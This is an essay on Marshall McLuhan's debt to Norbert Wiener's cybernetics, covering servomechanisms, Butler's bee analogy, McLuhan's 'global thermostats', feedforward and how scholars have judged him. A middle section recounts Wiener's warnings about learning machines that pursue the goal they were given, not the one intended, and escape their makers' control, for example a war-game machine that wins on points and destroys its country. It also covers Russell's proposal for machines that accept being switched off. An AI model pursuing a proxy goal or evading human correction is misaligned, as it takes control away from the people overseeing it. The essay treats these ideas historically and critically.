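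The word "servomechanism" also fits poorly with McLuhan's claim that users are numb. A servomechanism that cannot sense its error does not work. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gives the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals from them about his position. If McLuhan's users were numb in that way, they would be useless to their tools. McLuhan could answer that they are numb to something else. The executive feels every minute of his lateness but doesn't notice that clocks have changed how he thinks about time. This answer rescues the argument, but McLuhan would have to admit that the numbness and the feedback concern different things.

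McLuhan adds that people must serve their tools "as gods or minor religions" to use them at all. This requirement seems to rest partly on a pun, since "servomechanism" and "serve" both go back to the Latin word for a slave. But a servomechanism such as a ship's steering engine only follows the helmsman's wheel, which involves no worship.

### Bees and machines

The chapter's most famous sentence begins, "Man becomes, as it were, the sex organs of the machine world". McLuhan writes that people enable the machine world to fertilise itself and "to evolve ever new forms", as bees do for plants, and that machines provide wealth in return. Later in the book he drops the "as it were" and writes that "men have always been the sex organs of the technological world". A third version, in the March interview in Playboy (1969), changes "new forms" to "higher forms", which adds a claim about progress that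 the 1964 sentence does not contain.

Samuel Butler used the bee before McLuhan did. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a treatise on the danger of machines, which considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. The treatise answers that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Butler adds that each part of a steam engine has "its own special breeders".

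McLuhan knew the book well before he wrote to Wiener. In *The Mechanical Bride*, McLuhan (1951) quotes Butler on the "self-regulating, self-acting power" of machines and says that the automatic factory is near. He also credits Butler with seeing that machines evolve with the help of the people who tend them, while those people grow rigid and thoughtless like machines. These passages already contain much of the argument of "The Gadget Lover", but they don't draw on cybernetics.

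The comparison with bees and flowers supports machine autonomy less than it seems to. Plants and bees have shaped each other over a very long time, to the benefit of both, and neither directs the other. People can also decide, at least sometimes, that there should be no more of a certain kind of machine, which bees cannot do with flowers. McLuhan, too, believed that people have this choice. In the chapter after "The Gadget Lover", he says that we can "think things out before we put them out", and he hopes that his book will bring "an increase of human autonomy".

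### Global thermostats and governing machines

By 1969 McLuhan imagined that people could hand some of this control to a computer. He told Playboy's interviewer, Eric Norden, that a computer could run a set of "global thermostats", arrange life to make people as aware as possible, and manage the sensory life of whole populations by adjusting their media. Italy might get five hours less television during an election, so that people would read newspapers. Venezuela might get 25 hours more, to cool a "tribal temperature" that radio had raised the month before.

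Norden asked how this would differ from brainwashing. McLuhan conceded that it could be brainwashing "or far worse", and said he did not want to resemble a Hiroshima physicist praising nuclear energy in the first days of August 1945. But he also called such alarm "useless and distracting". He insisted he was predicting, not advocating, and later said he viewed the upheavals of the electric age with "total personal dislike". These reservations are serious, but he also claimed that he couldn't stop the trends even if he thought them disastrous.

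As engineering, the plan lacks most of what a thermostat needs. It has no way to measure Venezuela's temperature, and McLuhan does not say how he arrived at 25 hours. It also depends on his theory that television cools people down. If television excited them instead, the computer would respond to their excitement by scheduling more television, which would excite them further.

McLuhan compares the plan to municipal lighting, which leaves each person free to adjust a lamp at home. The comparison undermines his case, because a householder with a dimmer chooses the target brightness, whereas under his plan someone else would choose the target for the whole of Venezuela.

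Wiener had already discussed a similar idea, the *machine à gouverner* or governing machine, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had imagined it in his review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. The machine would collect data on production, markets and average psychology, and work out how a situation would probably develop. It would make the state the best-informed player in every game, able to offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and "planned co-operation". Dubarle doubted that its predictions would be stable, because people change the rules as they react to results. He thought that stabilising them would require a public either ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit or willing to leave decisions to a privileged few.

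Wiener thought this machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. Such machines were "helpless by themselves", but he feared that a group of people could use them to control everyone else. Leaders might also govern through techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought the variety of human behaviour still protected people, because a machine could dominate only a society in which individuals hardly differed.

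Wiener's objection is a better guide to McLuhan's global thermostat than McLuhan's own comments, because it addresses who would control the programming. McLuhan says that its content is "in our own hands", but he doesn't say whose hands.

### Machines that pursue the wrong purpose

Wiener grew more worried about the machines themselves as they began to learn. In his 1960 article he reported that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. He said that it therefore escaped its maker's fully effective control. He had dismissed Butler's warnings as figures of speech in 1954, but now criticised people who "pooh-poohed" them.

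Wiener argues that a machine pursues the purpose people give it, which may differ from the one they have in mind. He imagines a learning machine that trains on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game leave out national survival, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. The mistake would matter less if people could see it and step in, but a fast machine may finish before they understand what it is doing. Wiener concludes that when we cannot interfere in time, we need to make certain beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

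His example of a bottle factory shows how the two parts combine. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, an owner who checks after a week has 70,000 surplus bottles, while one who checks after 180 days has 1.8 million. The purpose is equally wrong in both cases, so the larger surplus comes from the delay.

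In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observes that people usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with their hopes, so that "the feedback goes through us". Machines that nobody can inspect until the process ends remove this check. He writes that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless he could take over with a handle. He also warns that fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, help only against dangers that someone has already recognised. For translation and medical diagnosis, he recommends keeping a human expert in the system as a critic.

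Wiener thought some people would rather not have that job. He called them "gadget worshipers" and suspected that machines appealed to them partly because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision. McLuhan's gadget lovers have a similar name, but they are numb rather than evading responsibility.

### Two claims about autonomy

Wiener and McLuhan both describe people losing control, but in different senses. Wiener is writing about a particular goal-seeking device, and the remedy is to give the device a better goal or give people a reliable way to stop it. McLuhan's claim is about technology as a whole and the people who depend on it. It doesn't require an intelligent machine and applies even to tools as simple as a canoe.

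A driver who uses satellite navigation every day may lose the ability to find her way without it. The device passes Wiener's tests because it directs her where she asks and she can switch it off at any time, yet she depends on it in McLuhan's sense. Conversely, a bottle factory can run out of control even if nobody depends on it. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other.

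Wiener's claim has directly influenced arguments about AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the 1960 sentence about purposes. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. Other links are only resemblances. *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how much the article overlaps with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The overlap shows that people reached similar conclusions, but not that they got them from Wiener.

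McLuhan's influence is easy to document but less exact. Kevin Kelly, in *What Technology Wants* (2010), credits McLuhan and others with the idea that clothes extend the skin and wheels the feet. He argues that technology extends human minds more than bodies, and that technology as a whole has tendencies of its own. This goes further than McLuhan's comparison of humans to bees, in which people only help machines to evolve. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes, as McLuhan does, how people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. But Winner drew chiefly on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, so this is better treated as a resemblance than as McLuhan's influence.

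In *The Evolutionary Chain of Eight Forms of Language*, which places chatbots at the end of a chain of languages beginning with speech, Logan (2023), a physicist who wrote with McLuhan in the 1970s, quotes the bee passage in full. He takes it to suggest, "in a certain sense", that many new technologies would soon emerge, and lists six, from personal computers to AI. However, the passage gives no timeframe, and Logan does not discuss what it implies about dependence.

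*Plant Dicks*, an undated blog essay, is a less substantial source but asks a better question: if people are to machines as bees are to plants, what happens to people once machines can make machines? McLuhan's comparison assumes that machines need people, which gives people some power over them.

Wiener considered machines that could reproduce without human help. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he describes a way for one machine to copy another whose inner workings nobody knows. Both receive the same random electrical input, and a circuit compares their outputs and directly adjusts the second machine's controls until it behaves like the first. Wiener adds that small copying errors would supply the variation that evolution needs. Machines that reproduced this way would no longer need the human help that McLuhan compared to bees pollinating plants, and people who still depended on the machines would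 no longer have that help to offer in return.

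## How scholars have judged McLuhan's debt to Wiener

Scholars disagree about how much McLuhan owed to Wiener, partly because they mean different things by a debt. The loosest standard requires only that McLuhan had read Wiener's work. A stricter one requires that he used Wiener's terms to make his own arguments. The strictest requires that an argument of his would fail without an idea from cybernetics. A rough way to check for this dependence is to replace the borrowed word with an ordinary one and see whether anything is lost. When McLuhan told Innis that he hoped for "feedback" from the readers of his weekly sheet, he could have written "replies".

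McLuhan's letter of March 1951 shows that he had read Wiener, since it discusses passages from Wiener's book. His vocabulary is weaker evidence than it looks, because many people were using the same words by the 1960s, and a professor of English could have picked up "feedback" in 1964 without reading Wiener. Ronald Kline argues in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) that cybernetics gave rise to the idea of an "information age". In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (2017), a review of Kline's book for Issues in Science and Technology, David Auerbach reports that cybernetics was at once a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword and a fad.

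Auerbach adds that Kline shows Wiener to have been much more inclined than Shannon to confuse the meaning of a message with its formal measure. McLuhan's loose use of "information" may therefore owe something to Wiener's example, though McLuhan went much further. Auerbach doesn't mention McLuhan, but a short review of a 352-page book leaves out many people, so the omission isn't evidence of Kline's own view of him.

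### Joyce or Wiener

Donald Theall, a literary scholar who belonged to McLuhan's circle in Toronto in the 1950s, argues for literature's influence on McLuhan. *McLuhan, Telematics and the Toronto School of Communication* (Theall, 1986) begins with *The Road to Finnegans Wake*, a book McLuhan often spoke of writing but never wrote. While writing *Finnegans Wake*, Joyce told his patron Harriet Shaw Weaver that he was one of the world's greatest engineers. The poet Paul Valéry held that engineers and poets use the same method. According to Theall, Joyce and Valéry confirmed McLuhan's interest in the artist as a "super-engineer", and McLuhan's vision of an electronic utopia came more from modernist art than from popular culture.

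This fits well with the 1951 letter, in which McLuhan told Wiener that Rimbaud had discovered the principle of the vacuum tube. He evidently came to cybernetics with the poets already in mind. But Theall is comparing modernist art with popular culture, and he mentions cybernetics only in passing, without weighing Joyce against Wiener.

Theall comes a little closer to doing so in a later essay, *The Toronto School of Communications* (2008). He calls Joyce McLuhan's "prime literary influence", which still ranks Joyce only among writers. He says that two engineers, James Hamm and Arthur Porter, brought a knowledge of electronics and cybernetics to the Toronto group after it had formed. They may have improved McLuhan's understanding, but they cannot have introduced him to Wiener, because McLuhan wrote to Wiener in 1951, two years before the group's seminars began. Theall also mentions that the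 seminars' early library held books by the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Both had taken part in the Macy conferences in New York, where cybernetics took shape, so McLuhan could also have met some of its ideas through anthropology.

Chrystall (2007), in *The New American Vortex*, a doctoral thesis based on McLuhan's papers, also puts literature first. He argues that nobody can properly understand McLuhan without considering both Cicero's ideal of the orator who combines eloquence with wisdom and the programme of Joyce, Pound, Eliot and the painter and novelist Wyndham Lewis. He does not include cybernetics among these essential influences.

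Chrystall applies something like the standard of dependence to McLuhan's work as a whole, and on that scale he is probably right, because McLuhan is much harder to imagine without Joyce than without Wiener. The answer can still differ for a single argument. The separation of control from power helps explain why one machine can make eighty different tailpipes, and Joyce does not.

Cameron McEwen, who writes the blog McLuhan's New Sciences, gives cybernetics a larger place. He says in the introduction to his excerpts on poetry and the vacuum tube that several people prompted McLuhan "in different ways in the late 1940s" to ask how literature and science might illuminate each other. He names Wiener and Deutsch, along with Innis, Giedion and the classicist Eric Havelock.

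McEwen's six excerpts, from 1951 to 1955, are good evidence of McLuhan's reading and vocabulary, but they don't show that cybernetics was already a prompt in the 1940s. The earliest is the letter to Wiener, which is also the only one that refers to him. Innis's letter about the pamphlet extends the evidence back only to about 1950. By 1955 McLuhan was describing cathodes and grids in terms he could have found in a radio manual. McEwen does not rank the prompts, so his list is compatible with Theall's view, and both scholars give Giedion an important role.

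Some of what resembles Wiener in McLuhan's work may have come from talking to Innis, who had read Deutsch's pamphlet too. The title of John Bonnett's 2017 article, "The Flux of Communication: Innis, Wiener, and the Perils of Positive Feedback", also links Innis with Wiener.

### Feedforward as a test case

The word "feedforward" is a useful test of McLuhan's debt to Wiener because we can date its origin. I. A. Richards, the literary critic who had taught McLuhan at Cambridge, introduced it in 1951 in a talk on language at the eighth Macy conference. Logan (2015), in *Feedforward, I. A. Richards, Cybernetics and Marshall McLuhan*, notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* cites this talk as the earliest example of the word. Richards told the cyberneticians that feedforward stood in "obvious and superficial opposition" to feedback and was just as circular. He later called it "the necessary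 condition" of feedback.

Richards used "feedforward" to describe how speakers prepare their listeners. Logan's example is the baseball player Jackie Robinson, who in one game hit a single and then stole second base, third base and home. A listener who doesn't know the rules will not see why this was remarkable, so a good speaker explains them first. Richards expected some of his audience to object that feedforward was nothing but "taping", which meant feeding information into a computer on tape. Logan did not understand the word when he read the talk in 2013, and found it explained only in a book that Richards published in 1955. He points out that Richards had not provided enough feedforward for a later reader.

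Engineers use "feedforward" for control that acts on a forecast, which avoids the delay of feedback but depends on the forecast being accurate. Suppose the earlier heater, with k = 0.5, is holding a room at 20 degrees when someone briefly opens a window, which lowers the temperature by 4 degrees. With feedback alone, the room drops to 16, then recovers to 18 and 19. If the heater has advance notice, it can add 4 degrees' worth of heat as the window opens, and the room stays at 20. But if the window actually lowers the temperature by 6 degrees, the room falls to 18, and feedback has to make up the difference.

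All the dated uses of "feedforward" by McLuhan that Logan quotes come from 1968 or later. The subtitle of *War and Peace in the Global Village* (1968) calls the book an inventory of "Spastic Situations That Could be Eliminated by More Feedforward". In the 1969 Playboy interview, McLuhan proposes "a feedforward of thought" to link a world consciousness to a world computer, though "transmission" would work as well there. In *Culture Is Our Business* (1970), he writes of poets and artists, "They have no feedback, only feedforward." This is hard to reconcile with Richards's view that the two are reciprocal.

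McLuhan makes his best use of the word "feedback" in an essay on managers, where he says that feedback which relies on experience "is now too slow" and that "We must know in advance of action." He needs the technical contrast here to argue that a correction made after the event may come too late. He says the forecasts will come from recognising patterns in a process, but he does not say how accurate they would be, and the heater example shows that accuracy matters.

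He also thanked Richards for the word in a letter, which Logan dates to 12 June 1968 and *McLuhan to Richards July 1968*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, dates to 12 July. He wrote that "Your wonderful word" suggested to him "the principle of the probe" and the technique of suspended judgement. McLuhan's probes were provocative statements he made to see what they would reveal. Richards meant almost the reverse. His speaker expects a certain result and prepares for it, whereas waiting to see what a probe reveals is closer to feedback.

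Logan argues that feedforward helped McLuhan to develop seven of his ideas:

- a figure gets its meaning from the ground around it
- the user is the content of a medium
- the content of a new medium is an older medium
- the probe is a tool of research
- effects can come before causes
- researchers should avoid a point of view
- roles replace jobs in the electric age

The link with figure and ground is the most plausible. The context that a speaker supplies in advance is a kind of ground, and the message stands out against it. But psychologists had been using both terms for decades. Logan traces the idea that the user is the content to a 1923 book by Richards and C. K. Ogden, which held that a word's meaning depends on its context and on the reader's experience. McLuhan could have learned that at Cambridge without hearing of feedforward. And Edgar Allan Poe, whom McLuhan admired, had explained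 in 1846 how a writer can choose an effect and then construct a poem to produce it.

The dates are also a difficulty. McLuhan had already written about roles and jobs, and about older media as the content of new ones, in *Understanding Media* (1964). He may have known the word by then, since Richards's talk was published in 1952, but Logan only presumes that McLuhan came across it in one of Richards's essays.

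Logan also uses the term "feedforward" very broadly. He describes a probe as a kind of feedforward that McLuhan recommended, and a point of view as a kind that McLuhan avoided. He also counts a role as feedforward, because it determines what jobs a person does, and treats the telegraph's effects as feedforward for the telephone. If feedforward covers anything earlier that influences something later, it cannot explain why McLuhan had these seven ideas and not others.

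Logan concedes that nobody can establish "with absolute certainty" that the ideas came from Richards, and he offers the links as his own probes. He concludes by hoping he has demonstrated feedforward's "major role" in McLuhan's thinking, but his evidence better supports his earlier caution.

Logan is more convincing when he corrects Terrence Gordon, who wrote in 2010 that McLuhan had picked up the idea of feedforward at Cambridge in the 1930s. McLuhan's old literature teacher, I. A. Richards, did not use the word until 1951, when McLuhan was already teaching in Toronto. Logan accepts that Richards's lessons about context had prepared McLuhan to understand it. Feedforward is therefore poor evidence of a debt to Wiener, because McLuhan got the word from Richards, although Richards had coined it for an audience of cyberneticians.

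### "Baroque cyberneticism"

John Fekete credited McLuhan with little more than the vocabulary of cybernetics. In his McGill University master's thesis, *Marshall McLuhan: A Study in the Determinist Fetishism of Technology* (1969), he wrote that McLuhan had put some basic truths, often badly distorted, into "the new language of a somewhat baroque cyberneticism". The phrase comes from the foreword, where Fekete does not say which truths he means. None of his chapter headings concerns cybernetics.

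Fekete mainly criticises what he calls fetishism, by which he means treating media as the cause of everything and losing sight of the people and economic interests behind them. He thinks McLuhan knew better in *The Mechanical Bride*, where McLuhan criticised the Hearst newspapers for discussing freedom but never economic power. Fekete says McLuhan then dropped the subject of power himself.

This charge is more useful than the famous phrase because it points out that McLuhan did not take up Wiener's question of who would own the automatic factory.

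Fekete (1982) was kinder thirteen years later. In *Massage in the Mass Age*, he says he has no reason to retract his basic criticisms but wants to explain why McLuhan's writings still intrigue people. He calls "the medium is the message" a "cybernetic formula", again without explaining why. The description is only half right, because Shannon's measure ignores both a message's content and its effects on people, and McLuhan used "the message" to mean those effects.

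The essay also contains a better objection, which Fekete takes from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. Baudrillard argues that communication requires a receiver who can answer, and that the mass media prevent this. A television viewer in 1964 could switch off the set but could not reply. Broadcasters collected ratings, but these measured how many people were watching and showed very little about what viewers would have said. If Baudrillard is right, McLuhan was wrong to associate television with participation, because the viewer's side of the feedback loop was largely missing.

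Fekete also gives the best defence of McLuhan. He suggests that McLuhan exaggerated on purpose, because he believed that habit had made his audience inattentive and that cautious prose would not change this. On this reading, a statement such as "the medium is the message" is "a probe rather than a theorem", and readers should try it out instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. This is a good answer to critics who merely list McLuhan's overstatements. It also explains why he would borrow a technical term without its definition, since a suggestive word can prompt readers to look again at a familiar object.

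Fekete had anticipated the defence that McLuhan's arguments were probes. In 1969 he observed that an author who treats his arguments this way need not feel threatened when someone destroys them. A probe teaches people something only if some result would count against it. McLuhan also called alarm about unemployment "folly", and people who might act on that advice were entitled to ask for evidence.

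German media theorists hold a similarly mixed view. In *Medien verstehen*, a collection marking fifty years of *Understanding Media*, Heilmann and Schröter (2017) find the chapters on television and automation among the least thought through in the book, although their subjects should have made them central. They still credit McLuhan with posing the basic questions of media studies, including how the content of media relates to their effects. Their introduction does not mention Wiener. *Medien mit McLuhan*, a text from Humboldt University in Berlin, identifies imprecision in technical matters as McLuhan's weakness. Both criticisms make it less likely that McLuhan depended strictly on cybernetics, since he could not have based his argument on an exact definition that he didn't keep to.

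Robert Babe (2011) is more favourable to McLuhan's handling of information. In *Media Studies and the Double Dialectic of Information*, he argues that information is inherently "dialectical", criticises approaches that reduce it to something simpler, and offers the theories of Innis and McLuhan as exemplars. In 1951 McLuhan had used "dialectical" in a different sense, to criticise Deutsch and Wiener.

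### The observer in the system

The most ambitious claim is that McLuhan was ahead of the cyberneticians. *Second Order Cybernetics* (2024) describes a movement that developed between 1968 and 1975 and acknowledged the observer's role, which Western science had traditionally disguised. According to Scott's *Second-order cybernetics* (2021), Heinz von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from that of observing systems in 1974. An engineer who studies a heater as something separate from herself is doing first-order cybernetics. If she also asks how her own choices, such as measuring temperature and not humidity, affect what she finds, she has included herself in the system.

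In a 2025 post, Full-Stack Media Ecology calls McLuhan "The First Second-Order Cybernetician". The author spent a day in Toronto reading the notes McLuhan made in the margins of his copies of books on cybernetics, and reports that McLuhan understood the subject very well. The post quotes none of these notes, but they would be further evidence that he read the books.

The argument rests on McLuhan's article of the early 1960s about the psychologist Jerome Bruner and education. Full-Stack Media Ecology replaces McLuhan's terms in passages from the article with those of cybernetics, and takes the ease of doing so as proof that McLuhan was ahead of his time. The blogger admits that this is "pretty crude substitution". Where McLuhan wrote of "depth awareness of a simultaneous field of relations", the rewritten version has "the participation of the observer within a simultaneous field of relations".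 The blogger therefore added the observer, who is central to second-order cybernetics.

The post's main example, Claude Bernard's experiments on organs, has a similar problem because Bernard stood outside the animals he studied, as a first-order observer does. The author also replaces McLuhan's "closure" with "homeostasis", which is a different idea.

The article's opening question is better evidence. McLuhan wonders whether Bruner ever asked himself why all fields had suddenly accepted the "structural" approach, and later suggests that Bruner's own acceptance of it may have unconscious causes. He is asking a theorist to examine the conditions that produced his theory, which resembles what von Foerster later asked of cyberneticians. McLuhan was also fond of Poe's story of a sailor caught in a whirlpool, who is part of the system he observes and saves himself by studying how it moves.

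These examples show that McLuhan was interested in the observer's position, but he did not develop this interest into a theory of observation. Even if he did anticipate von Foerster, that would not mean he owed a debt to Wiener. In a 1974 letter to the historian Marshall Fishwick, quoted in the post, McLuhan explained where he got the structural approach: "I have acquired that approach through Joyce and Eliot and the Symbolists".
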